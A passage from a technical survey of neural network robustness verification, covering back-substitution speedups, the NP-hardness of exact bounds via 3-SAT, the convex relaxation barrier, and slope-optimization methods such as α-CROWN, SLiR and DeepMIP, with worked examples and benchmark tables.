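Substituting these gives 0.75a + 0.75b + 4.5, which is at most 6. The summary uses a high value for q in one expression and a low value in the other, the same error that makes forward bounds loose. The resulting loss is min(P, N) · (U − L), as in the comparison of forward and backward bounds. Here q has a positive effect of P = 1 and a negative effect of N = 0.5, and its two lines are U − L = 1 apart at a = b = 1, so the loss is 0.5.

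Block summaries reduce the work only by a constant factor unless the number of steps is limited, in which case the work is of order LN³. A variant that expresses each summary directly in terms of the network's inputs also achieves this order. On ResNet18 with pixel changes of up to 8/255, this variant averaged 984 seconds per image and proved 29 of 46 claims. Its peak memory on one image was 11.4 gigabytes, compared with 20.6 for DeepPoly. On ResNet34, which has 34 layers and 967,000 neurons, it averaged 1,297 seconds and proved 22 of 39 claims.

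DeepPoly did not finish checking any of these claims within the three-hour limit, so the experiments do not show how many provable claims BBPoly missed on residual networks. BBPoly's precision was close to DeepPoly's on most of the smaller networks, but much lower on a nine-layer fully connected digit classifier.

### Skipping neurons that are already stable

The savings described so far can all loosen the bounds, but skipping back-substitution for stable neurons does not, because a tighter pre-activation range would not change a stable ReLU's line. In the running example, intervals already show that the ReLU on s₀ is always on, so the verifier needs back-substitution only for s₁ and s₂.

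GPUPoly runs interval propagation first and back-substitutes only for neurons that still appear unstable. During the backward pass, it regularly computes concrete bounds for the remaining rows from the ranges of the layer it has reached. If a neuron is stable under these bounds, GPUPoly removes its row and continues with a smaller matrix. After bounding a layer, it runs interval propagation forward again from there, which may reveal more stable neurons in later layers. If every neuron stays unstable, the extra checks take negligible time compared with the substitutions.

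### Dynamic back-substitution

Kouvaros and colleagues' method, dynamic back-substitution, uses a sharper test to find neurons that become stable partway through the backward pass. The verifier first runs forward symbolic propagation and saves each layer's lower and upper functions of the input. It then back-substitutes for the neurons that this forward pass could not prove stable.

Suppose the verifier is computing lower bounds for a hidden layer and has reached an earlier layer j. Each remaining row bounds one neuron's pre-activation by a linear expression in the outputs of layer j. The verifier can go directly to the input by replacing those outputs with the saved forward functions and concretizing the result over the input region. If the lower bound is at least zero, the neuron's ReLU is always on, and the verifier drops its row. When computing upper bounds, it drops a row if the bound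 is at most zero, because the ReLU is then always off. The other rows continue backward as usual, so their bounds do not change.

The jump usually gives a tighter bound than forward propagation alone, since the verifier has already combined the coefficients from all the layers after j. It can also prove a neuron stable when numeric ranges are too loose to do so. Suppose a row in a deeper network has reached the expression 3.5 − y₀ − y₁, where y₀ and y₁ are the neurons of the running example. Both range over [0, 2], so the numeric lower bound is −0.5 and the row's neuron still looks unstable. The forward upper functions of y₀ and y₁ add up to a + 2. Substituting them gives a lower bound of 1.5 − a, which is at least 0.5, so the verifier can drop the row.

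The jump itself takes N²d multiplications for N rows over a layer of N neurons, where d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, this is as many as an ordinary substitution step takes for the whole matrix, but with a single input it is a thousandth as many.

A heuristic therefore determines at each layer whether to try the jump. It concretizes the rows over the layer's numeric ranges and counts how many neurons this proves stable. It then compares the computation needed to back-substitute those rows to the input with the computation needed for the jump. With five layers left and 1,000 inputs, the jump saves computation by this estimate only if more than 200 rows pass the numeric test. With one input, a single row is enough. The numeric count may be too low, because the jump may prove more neurons stable. If the row 3.5 − y₀ − y₁ were the only one that the jump could remove,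 the heuristic would count zero and skip the jump.

Kouvaros and colleagues timed the dynamic method on two ResNets and TinyYOLO, a small object detector, under changes in brightness. They also tested an eight-layer photograph classifier under bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness across an image. The table shows the change in running time compared with standard back-substitution, so a negative number means the dynamic method was faster.

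| Size of the change, ε | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | TinyYOLO | Bias-field classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | −2.3% | −1.4% | not tested | +18.2% |
| 10⁻³ | −16.2% | −5.1% | −4.5% | −16.0% |
| 10⁻⁴ | −37.9% | −23.9% | −51.3% | −4.2% |
| 10⁻⁵ | −38.6% | −35.4% | −1.9% | 0% |

On the bias-field classifier, the method was also 10.2% slower at ε = 0.06, the region size used in the verification competition. Large regions leave few neurons stable, so the checks take time without removing many rows. On the two smaller networks, the method also helps little for very small regions, probably because the forward pass already proves most neurons stable. The ResNets are deeper and larger, so their forward bounds are looser and leave more stable neurons for the dynamic test to find.

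The heuristic accounts for much of the saving. When the verifier tried the jump at every step, the saving on ResNet18 at ε = 10⁻⁴ fell from 37.9% to 9.2%, and the saving on ResNet34 disappeared.

Kouvaros and colleagues believe they were the first to use stable ReLUs to speed up symbolic propagation, but GPUPoly had already used numeric ranges to remove rows midway. Their experiments compare the method with their own implementation of standard back-substitution, not with GPUPoly, so they do not show how much the sharper test adds to the numeric one. Inside Venus, a complete verifier, the largest reduction was 27%, on ResNet18 at ε = 10⁻⁵.

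### Compilers for bounding methods

How fast a bounding method runs in practice depends largely on how well the software turns it into matrix operations. Researchers usually define methods like DeepPoly one neuron at a time, but fast programs process whole layers. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* presents Neuton, a compiler that turns per-neuron definitions into operations on whole layers. The DeepPoly description in Neuton takes 27 lines.

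Translating such a description literally wastes a lot of memory. To substitute for m neurons in a network of n neurons, the resulting code would copy the coefficients into an array of m × n × n numbers, multiply entry by entry and add up the results. Neuton detects this pattern and replaces it with one matrix product. Without this and similar rewrites, the methods that use back-substitution needed 31 to 130 times as much memory. Neuton also stores coefficients in blocks that match the network's layers and leaves out the empty blocks. Without this format, the methods with linear bounds ran about three times slower on average.

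On 32 networks, Neuton's version of DeepPoly was on average 13.3 times as fast as the original in the ERAN software package. It ran at 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA, a library with hand-written code. Memory use was still high. To bound ten images at once on the largest network, a six-layer convolutional classifier, Neuton needed 21.3 gigabytes and auto_LiRPA needed 24.0.

The compiler makes faster variants of back-substitution easy to test, though it does not change how the computation required by back-substitution grows. DeepPoly had an average precision of 74% over the 32 networks, compared with 23% for intervals. ReuseCert, which saves expressions from earlier back-substitutions and reuses them at later layers, was faster than DeepPoly on 24 networks, but its average precision was 53%. ZID uses zonotopes in the early layers, intervals in the middle and DeepPoly at the end. It was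 faster than DeepPoly on every network and had an average precision of 51%. SkipPoly changes DeepPoly's substitution so that each step refers to neurons two layers back instead of one. It matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on 16 of them.

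## Why exact bounds and the best layer-wise bounds are expensive

The shortcuts in the previous section mostly trade tightness for speed. A verifier can instead spend more computation on a tighter upper bound. The tightest possible bound is the network's true maximum, which is 6 in the running example, but every known algorithm for finding it takes exponential time on some networks. If the verifier relaxes each activation function separately, the lowest bound it can get in the example is 6.6. This bound takes only polynomial time, but to compute it in full, the verifier must solve two optimization problems for every hidden neuron.

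### A logic problem inside a network

The proof that exact verification is hard starts from 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three variables, some of them possibly negated, and it holds if at least one of the three entries is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause hold. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this formula as an example:

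(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

3-SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

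Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to translate any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network, so that a verifier for networks would also solve 3-SAT. Sälzer and Lange later found a translation that needs only one hidden layer. Their network has one input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and its output is

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − tⱼ).

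Here tⱼ is the sum of the three entries of clause j, where an entry is xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one.

The first sum is over the distances |xᵢ − ½|. With n variables, it is at most n/2, which it reaches only if every input is 0 or 1. For such inputs, the second sum is zero only if every clause has a true entry. The maximum of f over the box is therefore n/2 if some assignment satisfies the formula, and less than n/2 otherwise. An algorithm that computed exact maxima in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

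The formula above has four variables, so the value to reach is 2. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) satisfies all three clauses and gives an output of 2, while (0, 0, 0, 0) violates the first clause and gives 1.

Restricting the networks does not make the problem much easier. It is hard even for networks with one hidden layer, and Sälzer and Lange also prove hardness for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

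### Two repairs to the original proof

The 2017 proof had two gaps, one of which was in its test for keeping each input close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But every x in [0, 1] passes this test. For example, with ε = 0.1, the input x = 0.5 makes both terms zero. The network above instead uses the distances |xᵢ − ½| to keep each input close to 0 or 1.

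The other gap is in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. The original argument was that one can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. This takes polynomial time only if the numbers in the counterexample are short enough, and the proof did not show that a short counterexample exists whenever any does. Sälzer and Lange instead use an on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the proposed solution. For a fixed pattern the network is affine, so a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether some input in the region produces this pattern and violates the claim. Their argument also implies that if there is a counterexample, there is a short one.

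The difficulty comes from the number of unstable ReLUs, not the number of inputs. With k unstable ReLUs, a verifier has to solve at most 2ᵏ linear programs, so the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed k.

### Approximate bounds are hard as well

The 3-SAT network also shows that it is hard to compute an upper bound with a small guaranteed error, which would usually serve a verifier nearly as well as the exact maximum. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the maximum of f is at most n/2 − 1, as shown below.

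Suppose we round each xᵢ of an arbitrary input to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The rounded input must violate some clause. Let t be the sum of that clause's three entries before rounding. Rounding took all three entries down to 0, so the three inputs were a total distance of t from their rounded values, and the first sum in f is at most n/2 − t. The violated clause subtracts at least 1 − t, so the output is at most n/2 − 1.

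An algorithm that always gave an upper bound with an error below 1 would solve 3-SAT, because its bound would be at least n/2 for every satisfiable formula and below n/2 for every other formula. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap between the two cases to 1,000, so an error below 1,000 would then be enough to solve 3-SAT. The same scaling works for any fixed error, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one for all ReLU networks unless P = NP.

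Weng and colleagues proved a related result about the certified radius, the largest size of input change that provably cannot change the label. They measure size by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. Their proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets from a given collection that together contain all n elements. The network has one input for each set. All inputs start at 0, and raising one close to 1 selects its set. The output becomes positive only when the selected sets contain every element, so the size of the smallest change that makes it positive is almost exactly the number of sets in the smallest cover.

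Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate set cover within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. The same limit applies to approximating the radius. For n = 1,000, ln n is about 6.9. Weng and colleagues state the theorem with n as the number of hidden neurons, but in the proof n is the number of elements. A network made only of ReLUs needs additional neurons to compute the maxima and minima in the construction, so the constant in front of the logarithm may change, but the factor still grows without limit.

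### What hardness means for a particular network

These theorems apply to the worst cases in an infinite family of networks. They don't determine how long any particular network will take, which varies enormously.

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It can violate ReLU equations temporarily, then repairs them one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs are not enough. The number of nested splits stayed well below 300 during the search, so the solver never had to fix many of the ReLUs as on or off.

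The proofs could still take hours. For one input to one of these networks, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness against changes of up to 0.01, but 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for changes of up to 0.1. For another input to the same network, the times were 1 second and 863 seconds. A larger region usually makes more ReLUs unstable. Training also affects solving time, as Tjeng and colleagues showed with two networks of the same architecture.

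### One binary variable for each ReLU

Tjeng and colleagues' exact method describes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange give one such encoding. Take an unstable ReLU with pre-activation z in [l, u] and output y, and add a variable s for the part of z that the ReLU removes. The constraints are

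z = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ u(1 − b), s ≤ −l b, with b equal to 0 or 1.

If b = 0, s must be 0 and y = z, so the ReLU is on. If b = 1, y must be 0, so the ReLU is off. The encoding needs finite values for l and u, which always exist when the input region is a box. Sälzer and Lange allow any sufficiently large constants instead, but the tightest known range works best.

Stable ReLUs need no binary variable. The running example has five unstable ReLUs, so its program has five binary variables. The program's maximum is exactly 6.

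Solvers typically begin by letting each b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The constraints on y and s then allow some b if and only if

y/u + s/(−l) ≤ 1.

Substituting s = y − z and rearranging gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The other two edges are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, the latter of which follows from s ≥ 0. Allowing b to be a fraction therefore turns the exact encoding into the triangle relaxation. The solver then fixes some binary variables to 0 or 1 and solves more linear programs until it finds the maximum or runs out of time. If it runs out of time, it still has a sound upper bound and usually some inputs that give a lower bound on the maximum.

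### The linear program with triangles

With triangles in place of the ReLUs, the whole network becomes one linear program. In the notation of the general recursion, it is to maximize w h_K + d subject to the following constraints:

- h₀ lies in the input box;
- z_k = W_k h_{k−1} + d_k for every hidden layer k;
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for every unstable ReLU with input z and output h;
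- h = z for every ReLU that is always on, and h = 0 for every ReLU that is always off.

Every actual computation of the network satisfies these constraints, so the linear program's maximum is a sound upper bound. No convex relaxation of a single ReLU over the same range is tighter than the triangle. Linear programs take polynomial time to solve.

The linear program is fast but less precise, as the 3-SAT network shows. When every input is ½, the pre-activations ½ − xᵢ and xᵢ − ½ are zero, but their ranges are [−½, ½], so the upper edge of the triangle lets each ReLU output ¼. Each variable's two ReLUs therefore contribute ½, for a total of n/2. Each clause has t = 1.5, so it subtracts nothing. The linear program therefore returns n/2 for every formula, whether or not it is satisfiable.

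### Back-substitution and the dual

Wong and Kolter found that back-substitution corresponds to a feasible choice of variables in the dual of this linear program. These variables are non-negative weights on the constraints, and the best weights give the program's maximum.

Suppose back-substitution has reached a ReLU whose output h has coefficient g in the current upper bound. If g is positive, the method puts weight g on the upper edge, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). If g is negative, it puts weight α|g| on the lower edge h ≥ z and (1 − α)|g| on the lower edge h ≥ 0. Adding these two weighted constraints replaces gh with αgz, which is the same as the substitution step with a lower slope of α.

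The weights are usually not the best ones, because a simple rule picks α from the neuron's own range. Consider the output

ReLU(x) − ½ ReLU(x + 1) for x in [−1, 1].

Its minimum is −½, at x = 0. The second ReLU is always on, so a lower line with slope α gives the lower bound αx − ½x − ½. With α = ½, this bound is −½ everywhere, which is exact. With α = 0 or α = 1, it falls to −1 at one end of the interval. CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives −1. A linear programming solver gets −½ because it can use both lower edges at once.

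In the running example, however, solving the linear program does not tighten the bound. The program's maximum cannot exceed the 6.6 that back-substitution gave with lower slopes of 0, and the constraints allow an output of 6.6. This output occurs at a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1 when every neuron takes its true value except the ReLU on s₂, which outputs 1 in the network but can output 1.6 in its triangle. The total is then 2 + 3 + 1.6 = 6.6.

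### Where the last 0.6 comes from

A point in a triangle is a weighted average of points on the ReLU's graph. For example, the output 1.6 at s₂ = 1 comes from averaging the points at s₂ = 2 and s₂ = −3 with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The average input is 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 3 = 1, and the average output is 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 0 = 1.6.

Both cases can occur in the network, but they also determine s₁. When s₂ = 2, the first layer must have y₀ = 0, y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 0, so s₁ = 2. When s₂ = −3, it must have y₀ = 2, y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, so s₁ = −1. Averaging the cases with the same weights therefore gives s₁ = 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 1 = 1.4, but the linear program uses s₁ = 3. It can do this because the triangles for s₁ and s₂ are separate constraints and don't have to average over the same cases. A relaxation that covered both ReLUs together could exclude this combination, because s₁ = 3 is the maximum and occurs only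 when s₂ = 1, so the second ReLU would have to output 1.

Tighter ranges would not rule out the solution above. The ranges of s₁ and s₂ are already exact, and narrowing the range of s₀ from [0, 3] to its exact range of [0, 2] still permits the solution.

### Two programs for every hidden neuron

In larger networks the ranges are usually not exact. The tightest ranges within this approach come from Ehlers's method, which also bounds the hidden neurons with linear programs, two for each neuron. Programs for neurons in the same layer can run in parallel, but those for the next layer can't start until they finish.

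In a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, interval arithmetic gives exact ranges for the first layer. The second layer needs up to 200 linear programs, and the comparison with nine rival digits needs nine more, so a single image can require 209. Even for a network this small, a test set of 10,000 images can require about two million.

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with methods based on linear programs. On a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin took 1.12 seconds per image on one processor core and certified an average radius of 0.02216, with each pixel free to change independently. A linear-programming method took 52.7 seconds and reached 0.02428. The most thorough linear-programming version was too slow for this network. On the classifier with three layers of 20 neurons, it raised the average radius only to 0.0246, which closed less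 than 4% of the gap between Fast-Lin's radius and the exact one.

The gain was larger for changes limited by their ℓ2 norm. On the same small classifier, the average radius rose from 0.4652 to 0.7096. There is no exact value for comparison because Reluplex handles only changes limited pixel by pixel.

### The convex relaxation barrier

For given ranges, no method that relaxes each activation function separately can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the linear program with triangles. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to intervals, zonotopes and all the forms of back-substitution described so far, whatever slopes they use.

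It also applies to a method that appears to avoid relaxation, which takes the dual of the exact, nonconvex problem without first replacing the ReLUs by triangles. Salman and colleagues prove that this dual has the same value as the dual of the triangle relaxation. In the dual of the exact problem, each equation between neurons becomes a penalty, and the problem splits into small independent problems that each maximize a linear function over the graph of one ReLU. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, which here is the triangle.

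These results assume that the input region is convex and that the functions bounding the activations are not infinitely steep. They also assume that no two outputs of an activation layer share an input, which is true of ReLU, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and max-pooling with windows that do not overlap. Most importantly, they assume that the relaxation uses only the separate range of each pre-activation, without information about which values occur together.

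A verifier can therefore get past the barrier by splitting a ReLU into its two cases or by relaxing several neurons together. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) still cites the barrier as the reason bounds on single neurons can be too loose, and adds joint bounds for a few selected neurons.

### Twenty-two years of processor time

The theory does not show how far the best layer-wise bounds are from the exact bounds on real networks. In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured this gap by solving all the linear programs, two for each hidden neuron and one for each rival label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time.

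The table gives their results for three digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, each trained in a different way. The first two rows are lower limits on the share of test images misclassified somewhere in their region. The other rows are upper limits, which count every image the method could not prove robust. Back-substitution here means Wong and Kolter's version with its fixed slopes. The mixed-integer solver had a one-hour time limit.

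| | Adversarial training, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary training, ε = 0.03 | Training for certification, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found by an attack | 15.86% | 20.37% | 13.39% |
| Errors found by the mixed-integer solver | 16.25% | 20.43% | 14.45% |
| Upper limit, mixed-integer solver | 34.37% | 48.67% | 14.45% |
| Upper limit, all linear programs | 61.59% | 65.70% | 17.24% |
| Upper limit, back-substitution | 71.34% | 75.85% | 18.32% |

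For the adversarially trained network, solving all the linear programs lowered the upper limit by about 10 percentage points, and the mixed-integer solver lowered it by another 27. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust, but no method subject to the barrier can prove them robust using ranges from these linear programs. The solver's upper and lower limits still differ by 18 points because it ran out of time on many images.

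For the network trained for certification, by contrast, the solver finished within the time limit and found the exact error, 14.45%. Back-substitution gave a bound less than 4 percentage points higher, and the linear programs lowered that bound by only about 1 point. The network had been trained to minimize a bound of this kind, so the barrier was close to the exact error. This network was also robust enough to be useful at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4, a network trained in the same way misclassified 67.97% of unaltered images.

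Salman and colleagues also compared radii, using only ten images from each of two datasets. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful change an attack found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, and solving all the linear programs did not narrow this gap much. Some of the gap may arise because the attack does not always find the smallest change.

### The same function in a different network

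The barrier depends on how a network computes its function, so two networks with identical outputs can have different best layer-wise bounds. Suppose that a and b lie in [0, 1] and a network computes their maximum as

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The true upper bound is 1, but the linear program returns 1.5. The pre-activation a − b lies in [−1, 1], so the upper edge of the triangle gives b + (a − b + 1)/2 = (a + b + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at a = b = 1.

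Now add a second ReLU that never changes the result on this box:

1 − ReLU(1 − b − ReLU(a − b)).

Since a ReLU is never negative, the linear program returns an upper bound of 1, which is exact. The improvement disappears when the box shrinks so that a and b lie in [0, 0.5]. The true maximum is then 0.5, but the added ReLU is provably always on and has no effect on the bound, so the upper bound is 0.75 for both networks.

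## Tightening backward bounds: slopes, offsets and groups of neurons

In the running example, no choice of slopes brings the upper bound below 6.6, the limit for methods that relax each ReLU separately. Lowering the constant term brings the bound to 6.2, and relaxing two ReLUs together brings it to 6, the true maximum. Better slopes often help on larger networks too. All these improvements take extra computation. A verifier can also estimate the hidden ranges from samples, which tightens the bounds but leaves some inputs without a guarantee.

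### Optimizing the lower slopes

Since every lower slope between 0 and 1 is sound, a verifier can treat the slopes as variables and search for the values that give the tightest bound. *Fast and Complete* introduced this method, which later papers call α-CROWN. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that back-substitution produces with the slopes α, the verifier looks for

max over α of ( min over x in the region of L(x, α) ), with every slope in [0, 1].

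(The paper prints a minimum over α, which would select the worst slopes.) For an upper bound, the two operations change places.

Concretization solves the inner problem with a simple formula. For the outer problem, the verifier uses projected gradient steps. It computes the derivative of the bound with respect to every slope, moves each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint. Standard machine-learning software can compute the derivatives, because back-substitution consists mostly of matrix products.

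For the earlier output ReLU(x) − ½ ReLU(x + 1) on [−1, 1], the lower bound is −½ − |α − ½|. If the verifier starts from CROWN's slope of α = 1 and lowers α by 0.1 at each step, the bound rises from −1 to the exact minimum of −0.5 in five steps.

A verifier that stops after two steps has a bound of −0.8, which is loose but still sound because 0.8 is a valid slope. A verifier can therefore stop as soon as the bound is tight enough to prove the claim, even if the search hasn't converged. Steps can overshoot, so the verifier should keep the best bound it has found.

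### When better slopes beat a linear program

If the hidden ranges stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with the triangle relaxation, but gradient steps may not find those slopes. In that case, α-CROWN seems unable to give a tighter bound than the linear program.

But the hidden ranges also come from back-substitution, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. When α-CROWN changes a slope, it can narrow a later neuron's range, which lowers the upper line of that neuron's ReLU and tightens the output bound. A linear programming solver cannot adjust the ranges this way, because the constraint h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) would no longer be linear if the endpoints l and u were variables.

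In the running example, CROWN's slopes of 1 in the first layer led to loose hidden ranges and an output bound of 8.4. A linear program with these ranges also returns 8.4, because at a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, the pre-activations s₀, s₁ and s₂ all equal 2, but the triangles for the loose ranges allow ReLU outputs of 2.4, 3 and 3.

If the verifier instead lowers all three slopes to 0.9 and recomputes the ranges, the bound falls to about 8.14. With slopes of 0, it falls to 6.6, and the final pass no longer depends on the slopes.

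*Fast and Complete* reports the same pattern on a trained network. A linear program built from CROWN's hidden ranges gave a much tighter bound than CROWN itself, but the optimized bound soon became tighter than both. A new linear program built from the optimized ranges was slightly tighter still. α-CROWN can therefore beat a linear program with loose ranges, but it cannot beat the full procedure that solves two linear programs for every hidden neuron, because it is still subject to the convex relaxation barrier.

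According to the paper, the optimization is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program, but it takes far longer than a single pass of back-substitution. Kern and colleagues compared the optimization with a single pass on two digit classifiers with six layers of 500 neurons, using 100 images and pixel changes of up to 8/255. Taking 20 optimization steps for each bound raised the number of proofs from 27 to 33 on the network with sigmoid activations and from 10 to 20 on the one with hyperbolic tangents. The total time rose from 16.3 to 3,185 seconds on the first network and from 18.5 to 3,579 seconds on the second, nearly 200 times as long in both cases. These runs used four processor cores and no graphics card.

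### Slopes for other activation functions

The slope of ReLU's lower line is easy to change because every allowed line passes through the origin. For most other activation functions, changing the slope also means changing the offset, the constant that keeps the line on the correct side of the curve. Without a formula for that offset, the verifier has to check each new line, which takes too long if the slope changes at every gradient step.

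SLiR, the method that Kern and colleagues introduced in 2026, computes the offset from the slope. For an activation function f on [l, u] and any slope m, it sets

b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of ( f(z) − mz ).

The line mz + b(m) then lies on or above f throughout the interval and touches it somewhere. Taking the minimum instead gives a line that lies on or below f.

Some functions have a formula for the points where their slope equals m. The maximum must occur at one of these points or at an end of the interval, so a few evaluations are enough to find it. For tanh on [−1, 1] with m = 0.8, the curve has slope 0.8 at about −0.48 and 0.48. The difference tanh(z) − 0.8z is 0.038 at z = −1, −0.062 at −0.48, 0.062 at 0.48 and −0.038 at 1. The offset is therefore 0.062.

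If there is no such formula, SLiR encloses the function f between two piecewise linear functions before the optimization starts. This requires a Lipschitz constant K of f. Between two points where the verifier has evaluated f, the function must lie above a V formed by two lines of slopes −K and K. The verifier evaluates f near the lowest point of the V, splits the interval there, and repeats until the gap between f and the enclosure is small. It can then find a sound offset for any slope the optimizer tries by checking only the ends of each linear piece, without a new proof.

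Some slopes are sound but never useful, because another valid line is at least as tight everywhere. SLiR avoids them by allowing only slopes that occur on the boundary of the convex hull of the function's graph. For an unstable ReLU, this rule gives slopes from 0 to 1 below the graph and the single slope u/(u − l) above it, the same lines as before. For other functions, the allowed range can differ from neuron to neuron and can be narrow, such as 0.057 to 0.125 in one of Kern and colleagues' examples.

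The table shows how many of 100 images SLiR and α-CROWN each proved robust, before and after optimizing the slopes. The networks are small convolutional digit classifiers that use one of four smooth activation functions: GELU (which appears in several language models), Swish, Mish or LiSHT (z·tanh(z)). The second column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on the number that can be proved robust.

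| Activation | No counterexample found | α-CROWN, before → after | SLiR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 34 → 47 | 76 → 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 0 → 6 | 63 → 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 0 → 9 | 81 → 86 |

Most of SLiR's advantage on Mish and LiSHT comes from its starting lines, since optimization adds only three to five proofs. α-CROWN has no lines designed for these functions, so it breaks them into simpler operations and relaxes each one, which can make the result loose. SLiR gains little on functions for which α-CROWN does have its own lines. On the sigmoid network above, α-CROWN and the version of SLiR with exact offsets both proved 33 images, and on the tanh network SLiR proved 21 and α-CROWN proved 20.

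SLiR was slower than α-CROWN on most of the digit classifiers. With GELU, for example, it took 5,794 seconds, compared with 3,488 for α-CROWN. With Mish, SLiR was faster, at 6,213 seconds compared with 16,172, because α-CROWN had to propagate bounds through many simple operations.

### Detached bounds

SLiR finds the smallest possible offset for each activation separately. When a verifier adds the bounding lines of several activations, the offset of the sum may still be larger than necessary.

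In the running example, the upper bound a + 2 on s₀ is the sum of the upper lines for y₀ and y₁. The line for y₀ touches its ReLU at the corners of the input square where a and b are equal, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the line for y₁ touches its ReLU at the other two. At every corner, one line is exact and the other is 1 too high, so their sum is 1 too high. This is the smallest error anywhere in the square, so a + 1 is also a valid upper bound. It lowers the upper end of the computed range of s₀ from 3 to 2, which is the true maximum.

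Zelazny and colleagues call a bound like a + 2 detached, meaning that its error is positive at every input in the region. Their method, DeepMIP, looks for such errors during back-substitution and subtracts them. Suppose the verifier has replaced a weighted sum of ReLUs by a linear expression A, and let E be the error, A minus the weighted sum. Then

max(A − E) ≤ max A − min E.

Ordinary back-substitution uses only the fact that E is never negative, so it subtracts nothing. DeepMIP computes the minimum of E with a mixed-integer solver. This problem is much smaller than the problem of verifying the whole network because E contains only one layer of ReLUs.

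For the output of the running example, the first substitution gives A = 2y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 2.4. The error is

E = 2y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 2.4 − ReLU(s₀) − ReLU(s₁) − ReLU(s₂).

With y₀ and y₁ in [0, 2] and y₂ in [0, 1], its minimum is 0.4, reached for example at y₀ = 0, y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 0. The maximum of A over the inputs is 4 + 0.2 + 2.4 = 6.6, so the new bound is 6.6 − 0.4 = 6.2. Zelazny and colleagues give the maximum of A as 6.4 and get a bound of 6, which is the network's true maximum, but their steps prove only 6.2.

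The remaining 0.2 comes from treating A and E separately. A reaches its maximum when y₂ = 1, where the error is 0.6, but DeepMIP can subtract only the smallest error, which occurs when y₂ = 0. Still, 6.2 is below the 6.6 limit for separate relaxations, because the solver considers all three ReLUs together when it minimizes E.

DeepMIP solves one mixed-integer problem for every layer it passes through, so it must solve many to bound neurons deep in a network. A variant called MiniMIP solves only the last one. It back-substitutes as usual until the bound is a weighted sum of first-layer ReLUs, then maximizes this sum exactly over the input region. In the running example, MiniMIP finds the exact range of s₀ but leaves the output bound at 6.6, because the detached error arises in the second layer.

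Zelazny and colleagues tested MiniMIP on four fully connected digit classifiers, using the first 1,000 test images for each. They compared it with their own implementation of α-CROWN and with PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes groups of ReLUs together. The table lists the number of images proved robust and the average time per image.

| Hidden layers × neurons | α-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|
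| 5 × 100 | 207 (38 s) | 504 (123 s) | 581 (302 s) |
| 8 × 100 | 223 (88 s) | 427 (252 s) | 463 (452 s) |
| 5 × 200 | 349 (93 s) | 652 (222 s) | 709 (801 s) |
| 8 × 200 | 308 (257 s) | 600 (462 s) | 625 (1,121 s) |
| Total proved | 1,087 | 2,183 | 2,378 |

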